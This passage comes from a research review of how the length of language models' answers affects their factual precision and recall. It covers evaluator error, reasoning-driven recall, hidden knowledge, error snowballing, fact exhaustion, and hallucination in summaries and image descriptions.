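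GAMUT has a more serious limitation for tests of length, because its score covers only what is in the checks. Chen and colleagues explain that if a question asks for dishes, naming one outside the list neither raises nor lowers the score. The same presumably applies to an invented dish. A longer answer can therefore gain points for every match and lose none for fabricated items unless they contradict a check, so the score should be paired with a measure of precision.

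### Errors that change with length

Suppose an evaluator rejects 5% of true facts and accepts 20% of false ones, whatever the length of the answer. The measured difference in precision between short and long answers will then have the right direction but only 75% of its real size.

The problem is worse if one of the evaluator's error rates changes with answer length. Suppose a model's true precision is 90% at both 100 and 500 words, but the evaluator rejects 5% of the true facts in the short answers and 10% in the long ones, while accepting 20% of the false facts in both. Measured precision is then 87.5% for the short answers and 83% for the long ones. This 4.5-point drop comes entirely from the evaluator and is slightly larger than the drop Zhao and colleagues measured for GPT-4o. Their finding may still be right, but BAFE's overall agreement of 89.31% can't rule out this kind of error.

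An evaluator might reject more true facts in long answers partly because longer biographies include more minor details, which are harder to find in a source. Human annotators in Min and colleagues' study also made this mistake. They rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because his Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, although the newspaper's page does. Such errors make measured precision fall too steeply with length and a yield curve flatten too early. A web search helps with some of them, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that BAFE may miss facts recorded only in specialised sources such as scientific journals.

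Filler can raise measured precision if the evaluator splits it into facts that are easy to confirm. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had turned a single description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place. From another text it extracted the claim that 3.2 is a number. If long answers contain more of this material, it hides part of the fall in precision and inflates the number of true facts. Vague praise can lower measured precision, because an evaluator that looks for evidence of a judge's "commitment to justice" may find none and count an error. This makes precision appear to fall more steeply with length. Checking only verifiable claims reduces both problems.

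When a response restates a claim, the verdict on that claim counts twice. A closing summary usually repeats central facts, which are more likely to be true than minor ones, so it tends to flatten the precision curve. If Tarrow's long biography ended by repeating ten supported facts, its precision would rise from 75% to 78% and its count of true facts from 57 to 67, without any new information. Repeating an error would lower precision.

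Lenient judging also flattens the curve, because less accurate answers give the judge more false facts to accept. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT with retrieved passages as the judge, most of its errors were false facts it accepted. It overestimated the precision of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, by 5.1 points and that of ChatGPT by 6.8. It overestimated the precision of PerplexityAI, a search-based system more accurate than either, by only 0.8 points. That judge dates from 2023, and newer models may be stricter.

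A tester can measure these errors by having people check a random sample of facts from each requested length, without telling them which length a fact came from. This gives two error rates per length, the share of true facts that the evaluator rejects and the share of false facts that it accepts. Corrected precision is then:

(measured precision − share of false facts accepted) / (1 − share of true facts rejected − share of false facts accepted)

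For the 500-word answers in the example, this is (0.83 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.20), which gives the true value of 0.90. The sample needs to be fairly large because, at 90% precision, 200 facts include only about 20 false ones, too few to estimate reliably how often the evaluator accepts a false fact.

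## How writing more brings out facts a short answer misses

A longer answer has room for more facts, and its text may also cue the model to recall facts it would otherwise miss. Cueing is hard to isolate in a biography, where both effects happen at once. Most of the evidence for cueing comes from reasoning models, because researchers can lengthen the hidden reasoning while keeping the answer to a few words. Extra room in the answer then can't explain any gain in recall.

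### Success in at least one of k attempts

Several of these experiments use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a question is correct, averaged over all the questions. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With larger k, the measure shows whether a model can produce the right answer, even if it rarely does.

Suppose that a tester asks "Whom did Agnes Tarrow marry?" 100 times and the model answers "Hugh Pell" three times. To estimate pass@10, the tester works out how often a random ten of those answers would include at least one of the three:

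pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k wrong answers) / (ways to choose any k answers)

This gives a pass@k of 3% for one attempt, 27% for ten and 88% for 50. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so the other 97 samples could each contain a different wrong husband without changing the result. A high pass@k therefore shows that the model can produce the correct answer, but a user who doesn't already know it can't tell which name to believe.

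### The same models with reasoning on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, all of which can run with or without reasoning. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so a difference in recall can't come from extra knowledge. The researchers used 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, which asked which company made a product, which record label represents a musician, who wrote a work or who someone's spouse is. The EntityQuestions items have so many possible answers that lucky guesses are rare. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode.

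Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gap often widened as k increased. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k. The persistent gap suggests that reasoning brought out answers the model almost never gave without it. If reasoning only helped a model choose more consistently among answers it already gave fairly often, the gap would close at high k, because the model without reasoning would eventually produce those answers too.

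The Qwen result needs some caution because the sampling settings differed between the two modes. With reasoning off, a stricter cutoff excluded more of the improbable tokens, which reduces variety and could lower pass@k at high k. But Gemini 2.5 Flash used identical settings in both modes and still improved with reasoning on, so the settings can't explain the whole effect.

Reasoning normally helps by breaking a problem into steps, but 903 of the 1,000 SimpleQA-Verified questions needed only one. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, although there were too few complex questions for a precise comparison. Reasoning also helped the less accurate models more, which suggests that the stronger models already retrieve more of what they know without it.

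### Extra computation

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of sequential computation if it answers immediately after reading a question. Each token it processes before answering gives it another pass through those layers, so even meaningless text might help.

To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning, and then had the model answer. Compared with reasoning off, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

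To test whether the model simply performs better in reasoning mode, perhaps because it saw more examples of that mode in training, the researchers also ran it in that mode with a single "Let me think." The model did worse with this than with the repeated version, so the length of the filler mattered. One of their examples asks when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. In its normal reasoning, it only restated the question and planned a web search that it couldn't run, but it then gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered 2018 after the long filler, but gave a wrong answer after the single sentence.

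For a single answer, filler came close to real reasoning, which averaged 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller versions of the two sets. Most of the gain in single-answer accuracy may come from extra computation. Over the full range of k, however, filler never matched real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning probably matters more for answers that appear only after many attempts.

On SimpleQA-Verified, the gains from filler grew until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. A 500-word biography has roughly 700 tokens, well below that peak, but repeated filler is so unlike ordinary prose that the peak is weak evidence of the best length for a visible answer.

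### Related facts as cues

Much of the models' reasoning consisted of facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues proposed that recalling these facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, which they call *factual priming*.

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro list the facts stated in each piece of reasoning. They then removed facts that only repeated the question, along with any statement that linked the question to the correct answer or to the answer the model had given. They gave the remaining list to Gemini 2.5 Flash in two ways, once in place of its reasoning and once as ordinary text in the prompt with reasoning off. To control for the added length, they compared each version with meaningless sentences of similar length. The facts did considerably better in both cases. On EntityQuestions, the list used in place of reasoning performed as well as the full reasoning, with far fewer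 tokens.

In one test, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, it answered "Jitari Malla", which is wrong. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then deleted the statement about the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list with reasoning off. It again named Birendra. When they replaced the list with filler, it named the seventh king.

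A fact list could still mention the right answer in another context, which would make the question easier. The researchers checked this with a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer. The benefit shrank, but the list still did much better than filler. Elimination could also explain the Nepal example, since a list of nine kings rules out nine wrong answers. The facts help either way, but elimination would help less with an open question such as whom Tarrow married.

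### When the recalled facts are wrong

A model can also make up the facts it uses as cues. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every extracted fact with web search, then compared reasoning that had only correct facts with reasoning that had at least one false fact.

| Share of final answers that were correct | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| After reasoning with only correct facts | 41.4% | 71.1% |
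| After reasoning with at least one false fact | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Part of this difference arises because an obscure subject makes both the reasoning and the answer more likely to be wrong. The researchers therefore compared the two kinds of reasoning within each question, using only questions with at least ten examples of each. They plotted the share of correct answers after false facts against the share after correct facts and fitted a line. If the two shares were equal, the slope would be 1. It was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, a much smaller effect than the table suggests.

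Even those slopes are weaker evidence than they look. Some of the percentages come from as few as ten answers, and random error in the horizontal-axis values tends to flatten a fitted line, so the slope could fall below 1 without any real effect. Longer reasoning also has more chances to include a false fact, which makes it hard to separate the harm done by the error from the effect of whatever made the model write more. These data don't show how much a false cue misleads a model, though it may well do so.

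Selecting better reasoning improved accuracy in a simulation. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy was 27.9% overall, 30.2% when the researchers kept only reasoning that stated some facts, and 31.3% when those facts also had to be correct. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. Checking the facts depends on web search, so the final figure for each dataset doesn't measure what a model could achieve from its own parameters. The gains still suggest that a user who can check a model's intermediate claims should give more weight to answers that follow from accurate ones.

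### Stored facts and hidden knowledge

If reasoning improves retrieval, it should help most with facts that a model has stored but can't easily recall. Calderon and colleagues tested this by running their 13 models with and without reasoning. They counted a fact as known only if the model answered all four questions about it correctly in most of its attempts. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other leading models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. With reasoning, that share fell to 11% or 12%.

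Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but did not recall without reasoning. This range applies only to models trained to reason, which in this study were the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 families. Reasoning recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that the models did not seem to have stored. Some of those successes may be inferences from other facts or educated guesses, and others may be stored facts that the storage test missed.

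Reasoning also helped more with obscure subjects. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro recalled about 85% of its stored facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages, but only 63% from the least-viewed fifth. Reasoning added 11 percentage points for the popular pages and 20 for the obscure ones. It might help even more with someone like Tarrow, if the model has learned the facts.

Preceding text helped models recall facts in the storage test, where the leading models could supply nearly every fact once they had the passage before it, typically about 100 words. A model writing a biography creates similar context as it goes, though its own sentences may contain errors. Comparing the storage test results with what models counted as knowing exaggerates the benefit of context, however, because a model could pass the storage test by succeeding at either of two tasks but had to answer all four questions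 to count as knowing the fact.

Asking a model the same short question repeatedly doesn't bring out everything it has stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong.

The researchers then added the correct answer to the candidates whenever it was missing. They scored each candidate with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. On 7.2% of all questions, the model had also given the correct answer a probability below 1%.

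Gekhman and colleagues use the term *hidden knowledge* for cases in which a model's internal activity separates right answers from wrong ones better than any score based on its output probabilities. They measure separation as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. On average, a probe of the model's internal activity did 40% better in relative terms than the best score based on output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

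One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, presumably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. "Volvo" had a probability of 0.012, and the full answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples. The probe still ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second. The model's output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in only three of eight pairs, while the probe did so in all eight.

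Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, so the probe doesn't prove that there is a prompt that would bring these facts out. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some apparently hidden knowledge may surface in the right context, which is consistent with the gains from reasoning in *Thinking to Recall*. But those gains come from different and mostly larger models, so it's unclear whether reasoning would recover the facts the probe identified.

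### Why more reasoning soon stops helping

Letting a model reason can improve its recall, but prompting it to reason more may add little. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested recall on trivia questions and real Google searches. Forcing three open models to leave their reasoning empty lowered their scores by 6.9 points on average. Adding "think step-by-step" to a prompt that already allowed reasoning raised the scores of four models, including GPT-5.2, by only 0.8 points on average.

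Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, by rewarding it for correct answers to trivia questions. Its score on new trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, while the average length of its reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens. For many of the questions it learned to answer, it reached the correct answer earlier. Better retrieval therefore doesn't require much more text. On the harder SimpleQA questions, its score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not statistically significant.

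The strongest evidence against long reasoning comes from Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on three sets of factual questions with increasing amounts of reasoning. Accuracy did not consistently improve for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. The two Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but did not improve further at 2,048.

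These results are compatible with the gains in *Thinking to Recall*, which compared reasoning with no reasoning. Zhao, Hooi and Ng note that switching reasoning on can help even though the gains from adding more level off. They also counted wrong answers, which pass@k ignores. As GPT-5 mini's reasoning on SimpleQA grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, the share of questions it answered wrongly rose by more than 15 percentage points. For GPT-OSS-20B, 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA came from questions it had declined to answer with less reasoning. In one example, the model's reasoning about the date of an event went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure" as it made up supporting details, and the year was wrong.

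Zhao, Hooi and Ng also give a mathematical reason for the limit. Reasoning, repeated sampling and similar methods only process what is already in a fixed model, so they can't add information about the answer. If I is the information that the model contains about an answer, and m is the number of equally likely answers, then:

chance of error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

Suppose that Tarrow's wedding could have fallen on any of 1,024 days and the model contains no information about the date. With logarithms to base 2, the formula gives 1 − (0 + 1) / 10, so the model will be wrong at least 90% of the time however long it reasons. Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so the limit is loose. The calculation also assumes that nothing else the model knows gives a clue to the date. When the model has stored the date but fails to retrieve it, I is large and the formula's minimum error rate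 is much lower, so reasoning could help. This matches the difference that Calderon and colleagues found between stored facts and facts a model never learned.

### From hidden reasoning to a long visible answer

The reasoning experiments above all added text before a short answer. A 500-word biography also puts text before most of its facts, so the same mechanisms could operate there. The best evidence for this comes from Gekhman and colleagues, who turned reasoning off and found that related facts still improved recall when supplied as ordinary text in the prompt.

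The benefit of extra computation is less certain to carry over. The filler test used a model trained to reason and running in reasoning mode, and Gekhman and colleagues note that early studies of other models found no benefit from filler. Calderon and colleagues found that visible reasoning had mixed effects in models without that training. When they prompted Google's Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the models became more likely to get a question right at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to get it right consistently. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures. For Gemma 3, the extra text seems mainly to have made the answers more varied, which in a single biography would mean a mixture of new facts and new mistakes.

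Errors also matter more in a biography than in hidden reasoning. If a model's hidden reasoning includes a false date but still leads to "Hugh Pell", the user gets a correct answer. In a biography, the false date is part of the answer, even if it has little effect on later sentences. A biography also has no single question to guide retrieval, so the model may fill the space with whatever comes most easily and never reach the fact the user wanted.

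The test of GPT-4o by Zhao and colleagues is closer to ordinary use because it changed the length of the visible answer. Precision in biographies was 94.5% when they requested 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. The number of correct facts also depends on how many facts each answer contained. The 500-word biographies would contain fewer correct facts than the 100-word ones only if their total number of facts had grown by less than 4.4%, which is very unlikely when five times as many words were requested. If GPT-4o had written 20 facts about Tarrow in the short answer and 76 in the long one, as in the earlier illustration, the number of correct facts would rise from about 19 to 69 and the number of wrong facts from about one to seven.

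This strongly suggests that longer biographies contain more true facts, but it can't show how many of them the model recalled because of the text it had already written. To find out, a tester could ask directly about each correct fact that appears only in the long biography, using a new conversation with reasoning off. Where the model usually fails, the tester could ask again after supplying the biography up to that fact, and then with filler of the same length instead. Success only with the biography would point to priming, while success with either would suggest that the extra computation was enough. The test would still underestimate how much a biography helps, because a direct question such as "Whom did Agnes Tarrow marry?" already implies that she married.

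## Why accuracy falls as the requested length grows

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible reasons why GPT-4o's longer biographies were less precise. An early mistake might cause later ones (error propagation), the model might recall facts less well when more text precedes them (long context), or it might use up the facts it recalls reliably (fact exhaustion). They concluded that fact exhaustion is the main cause. Their results favour it over the other two, but would also fit a model that states its most reliable facts first and still has plenty left at 500 words.

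### How far precision fell

The biographies covered 183 people, some well known and some obscure. A second set covered 140 subjects that aren't people, such as the Hindenburg disaster, the Antarctic Peninsula and the Fields Medal.

For this second set, Zhao and colleagues found that precision, the share of facts that were supported, fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. It fell further in the biographies, from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. Subject mattered more than length, since even the 500-word descriptions of other subjects were more accurate than the 100-word biographies.

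These averages also give an estimate of marginal precision. If a longer answer repeats every fact in a shorter one and has r times as many facts in total, then:

marginal precision = (r × precision of the longer answer − precision of the shorter answer) / (r − 1)

Assuming that facts grow in proportion to words, r is 2 between 100 and 200 words and 2.5 between 200 and 500.

| Part of the biography | Estimated precision | Unsupported facts per 100 |
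|---|---|---|
| First 100 words (measured) | 94.5% | 5.5 |
| Next 100 words | 89.9% | 10.1 |
| Next 300 words | 89.4% | 10.6 |

The error rate nearly doubles after the first hundred words and then hardly changes. For subjects other than people, the same calculation gives 96.6% for the 400 words added to the shortest answer.

Gradual exhaustion should produce a different curve. If precision fell by two points with every hundred words, the fifth hundred would be 86.5% correct. The average at 500 words would still be 90.5%, but the average at 200 would be 93.5% instead of the measured 92.2%. Some of that 1.3-point gap could be chance, because the biographies cover only 183 people, but the measured figures fit better with a small core of very safe facts, followed by a large supply that the model gets right about nine times in ten.

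GPT-4o could also run out of reliable facts about some people early on without this showing in the average. If, after the first hundred words, it were right only half the time about the most obscure 15% of people but 96.5% of the time about everyone else, the added text would still average 89.5% accuracy at every length. Agnes Tarrow would probably be in the obscure group.

The estimates don't depend much on the assumption about the number of facts. If the longer biographies were wordier and contained only 1.8 and 3.6 times as many facts as the short one, marginal precision would be 89.3% and then 88.8%.

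The assumption that longer answers keep the earlier facts is less safe, as the two versions of Kakru's life showed. Suppose a 200-word answer has 40 facts but keeps only 15 of the short answer's 20, with the usual precision of 94.5%. Its new facts would then be 90.8% correct, about a point above the estimate. The calculation also counts an error against the new facts if the model gets a date wrong that it gave correctly in the short answer. The half-point difference between the last two rows of the table therefore means very little. The drop after the first hundred words is large enough that it would remain after these corrections, though part of it could come from an evaluator that rejects more true facts when they are minor.

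### Whether one mistake leads to another

To look for error propagation, Zhao and colleagues marked each fact in a biography 0 if it was supported and 1 if it wasn't. They then calculated the *autocorrelation*, which measures how closely each mark is related to the mark k places later:

r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

Here x_t is the mark for fact t, and x̄ is the average mark in that answer. The upper sum covers every pair of facts k places apart, and the lower sum covers every fact.

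The average autocorrelation of errors in neighbouring facts was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B. It was close to zero for facts two to eight places apart. Zhao and colleagues call the effect weak, but it isn't trivial for the next fact. With an error rate of 10%, an autocorrelation of 0.1 means that the chance of an error is 19% just after another error and 9% just after a correct fact. Part of the correlation may come from how evaluators split sentences. If a model invents a husband for Tarrow, his name and profession count as two adjacent errors, although the model made only one mistake.

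Because the formula subtracts each answer's own average, it would miss a mistake in the opening words that made everything after it equally unreliable, but it would detect a sharp decline towards the end. If 16 of the 19 errors in Tarrow's long biography were among its last 26 facts, as in the earlier illustration, the autocorrelation would be about 0.35 for neighbouring facts and still 0.24 for facts eight places apart. Accuracy in GPT-4o's biographies can't typically have fallen that sharply. A decline as mild as the one in the table above would be too small for this method to detect.

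Zhao and colleagues also planted errors to see whether they led to more errors. They had a model make the first sentence of each biography false. In one example, it changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. They then had GPT-4o continue from either the original or the altered sentence.

| Precision | After the original sentence | After the altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
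| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.79% | 91.17% |

The planted errors had almost no effect on later text, but most of each altered sentence was still true. Even after three rounds of prompting, the alterations added only about one false fact for every seven in the sentence. Many of these false facts were details that did not need to come up again in the biography. One altered sentence moved the radio broadcaster Mike Trivisonno from Cleveland to Cincinnati, but the model put his show back in Cleveland when it continued the text. It also left out his date of birth, which the original version had got wrong. Such omissions may explain why precision rose slightly after the altered sentences, when the model wrote an average of 58.6 further facts instead of 60.4.

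The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o can ignore a small planted error. An error that the model makes itself, about a central fact, might do more harm. For instance, if a model mistook Tarrow for a zoologist, it might go on to invent the animals she studied, her expeditions and her museum posts.

The column for the original sentence also shows a five-point drop in precision by the second sentence. A biography usually opens with nationality, profession and dates, which are often the easiest facts to recall. A drop this early is more likely to come from the model stating easier facts first than from it running out of facts.

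### When later text has to defend an earlier claim

Errors can propagate much more strongly when a model has to justify what it has just written. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The sets covered whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", and they were usually wrong. ChatGPT averaged 39.9% correct and GPT-4 averaged 16.6%.

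After a wrong answer, the models made up claims to support it. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which actually equals 9,685. When Zhang and colleagues checked such claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Fact exhaustion can't account for the rejected claims, because the models still had the knowledge needed to avoid them.

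Zhang and colleagues chose questions that a model can't reliably answer in one step, so it was likely to commit to a wrong answer before working through the problem. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt removed all the errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to 10% or less for prime numbers and 30% or less for flights. Current reasoning models can work through a problem before they start their visible answer, so they may be less prone to this kind of snowballing.

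They also suspected that snowballing occurs in open-ended writing, but they didn't test it there. The GPT-4o results suggest that snowballing is usually weak in biographies. This is consistent with the findings on yes-or-no questions if errors spread mainly when later claims have to agree with earlier ones. Most statements about Tarrow's mosses don't depend on the year of her marriage. But if the model were asked "Why did Agnes Tarrow leave Scotland for good?", it would have to start a story, and every further sentence would have to fit that story.

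### Whether the preceding text does harm

To test the effect of long context, Zhao and colleagues asked for a biography in two sections. The first covered the person's early life or personal life, and its requested length varied from 100 to 500 words. The second, which they checked for accuracy, was always 200 words on the person's career.

The career section was about equally accurate whether the section before it was short or long. Its precision was 92.50% after an early-life section of about 100 words and 92.26% after one of about 400. With a personal-life section before it instead, its precision was 92.49% after about 150 words and 92.79% after about 450. These figures are averages over three runs.

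This result also counts against error propagation, because a longer opening section would normally contain more mistakes, yet the career section did not get worse. It also shows that writing about someone's childhood doesn't use up what the model knows about their career, so if the model does run out of facts, it runs out of facts about a particular topic.

However, 450 words is a very short context for a current model. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models on supplied documents, using questions about things that don't exist. With 32,000 tokens of text, seven models made up answers to fewer than 10% of these questions. With 200,000 tokens, every model tested made up answers to at least 10%. This doesn't contradict the result for biographies, because searching a document is a different task from continuing one's own text. But it suggests that long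 context is harmless only up to a point.

### Whether the model runs short of facts

To test fact exhaustion, Zhao and colleagues used the matched design described earlier to compare 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. For early life and career, precision was 86.02% when each answer stayed on one topic and 88.27% when it covered both. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.49% and 85.35%. Across all the pairs they tried, covering two topics raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 points.

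In the two-topic setting, the two 200-word passages on each topic probably repeated many of the same facts, so the comparison is roughly between the first 200 words on a topic and the first 400. For early life and career, the first 200 words were 88.3% correct and, under the same assumptions as before, the second 200 were about 83.8% correct. For early life and personal life, the corresponding figures were 85.4% and about 79.6%.

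This may explain why marginal precision levelled off in ordinary biographies. In 500 words on a whole life, the model can move to a topic with new safe facts before it runs out of them on the previous one. It can't do that if it has to write 400 words on Tarrow's childhood. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would reconcile the early drop and near-plateau with a shortage of facts on individual topics.

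The evidence for exhaustion is still indirect. It comes from one model, which always chose the most probable token, and the differences are only two or three points. The design rules out total length and choice of topic as causes, but not error propagation or long context within a single topic, because the planted errors were mostly small and the test of long context changed topics just before the part that was scored. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for other models.

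Their account of exhaustion also combines two possibilities, because they describe the later details as both less certain and speculative. The model may still be recalling facts it learned less well, or it may have none left and be guessing. Precision alone can't distinguish these. A researcher could test this by asking about each false claim from the end of a long answer in a new conversation. If the model then gave the right answer, it had not run out of facts, and something about the long answer had interfered with recall.

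### When the prompt fixes the facts

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) ran a similar comparison in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They prepared five questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, such as the Punic Wars, and asked each topic's questions both separately and together in one prompt. They tested 16 small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Because the prompt asked for five specific facts, the models couldn't choose the ones they were most likely to get right.

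All but the two smallest models did better when they answered the questions separately. Part of the loss in longer answers therefore came from facts the models could recall in short ones. Fact exhaustion doesn't explain this, because the combined prompt asked for no additional facts.

In the combined answers, average accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. Position itself may have caused the decline, but two other explanations are plausible. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions from each article and may have put the basic ones first, and the paper doesn't report a test with the order shuffled. Some models may also have skipped later items because the prompt asked for a concise reply, and the judge marked missing answers as wrong. Comparing accuracy at the five positions when each question is asked separately would show how much of the decline comes from harder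 questions.

Answers also tended to be right after right answers and wrong after wrong ones. After four correct answers, the chance of a fifth was 57%, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three wrong answers in a row, accuracy was 24%, down from 45%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as momentum within an answer. But the pattern could also arise because a model knows more about some subjects than others. A model that knows a lot about the Punic Wars will get most of the five facts right even if no answer influences the next. Zhao and colleagues used a measure of autocorrelation that removes these differences between subjects, and they found little correlation beyond the neighbouring fact. The comparison between separate and combined questions is therefore better evidence than the momentum figures.

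### Late errors in long summaries

A model that summarises a document is given the facts, so it shouldn't need to rely on uncertain memories, but errors can still cluster at the end of the summary. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise Wikipedia text of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The summaries were either 100 to 200 words long or up to 30% of the length of the source. The researchers divided each summary into five equal parts and scored how well the source supported the facts in each part.

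When Llama 3.1 8B summarized a source of 8,000 tokens, the five parts of its long summaries scored 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61, from first to last. Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also did worst near the end, and the decline was steeper in long summaries than in short ones. Mistral 7B showed no consistent decline and was often least accurate at the beginning.

The accuracy of human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the late decline doesn't seem to be inherent in summarising. Yang and colleagues suggest that models come to rely more on their own text and less on the source. They measured *attention weights*, which control how much each token affects the processing of later ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the weight on the last sentence of the summary was nearly four times that on the first or middle sentence, while in Mistral 7B the three were similar. This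 fits their explanation, but it is a correlation across two models that also differ in many other ways.

Their scoring may exaggerate the decline because it compares each fact with one piece of the source at a time and keeps the best match. A closing sentence that correctly combines several passages could therefore score badly. But in one test of remedies, summarising the source in chunks and then merging the summaries reduced the gap between the last part of the summary and the rest from 10.3 points to 2.0. This suggests that at least some of the decline is real and depends on writing the whole summary in one pass.

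This evidence supports long context as an explanation for the fall in accuracy in biographies written from memory more strongly than Zhao and colleagues do. However, summarizing a text is a very different task from writing a biography from memory. A summary of an 8,000-token text can run to well over 2,000 tokens, and the model may lose track of the source, which can't happen when there is no source.

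### Image descriptions and the supply of facts

Models that describe pictures sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Zhao and colleagues cite *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that longer descriptions don't lead to more hallucination. Zhou and colleagues also found that the invented objects appear mostly towards the end of a description. Both findings can be true because Zhou and colleagues measured position as a fraction of the description's length, so an error in the last line counts as late whether the description has three lines or thirty.

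Zhou and colleagues attribute the late errors to accumulated mistakes and uncertainty. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested a different explanation on three open models and 500 photographs in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*. They either cropped each photograph to about a third of its area, or added two sentences of description to the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier, and the more description the prompt contained, the earlier they appeared.

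They conclude that context matters more than length, because a model tends to avoid inconsistency and repetition while still giving a complete answer. Their experiment is also a fairly direct test of exhaustion. Cropping the pictures and adding description both left fewer real objects to describe, and the model began describing invented ones sooner. Cropping may also have made the pictures harder to interpret, but that wouldn't explain the effect of the added description. The biography experiments never changed the supply of facts in this way, but one could do so by listing 20 true facts about Tarrow in the prompt and asking for 200 words of other information. If exhaustion is the cause, errors should appear earlier than in an ordinary biography.

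A longer answer is more likely to contain at least one error even if its precision is the same. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing an error, and one with 60 claims has a 95% chance. Some results on images are therefore weaker evidence about precision than they appear. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested descriptions of chest X-rays by several models, including Gemini 3 Flash, and found hallucinations in 97.3% of the longest fifth of answers, compared with 34.6% of the second-shortest fifth. The rate was higher in the shortest fifth, at 59.1%, because one model gave short but inaccurate answers.

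### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of biography experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest match is the benchmark in *Beyond Questions*, for which Giordano and Razniewski (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model for everything it knew about a subject, as short separate statements, and checked these against Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages.

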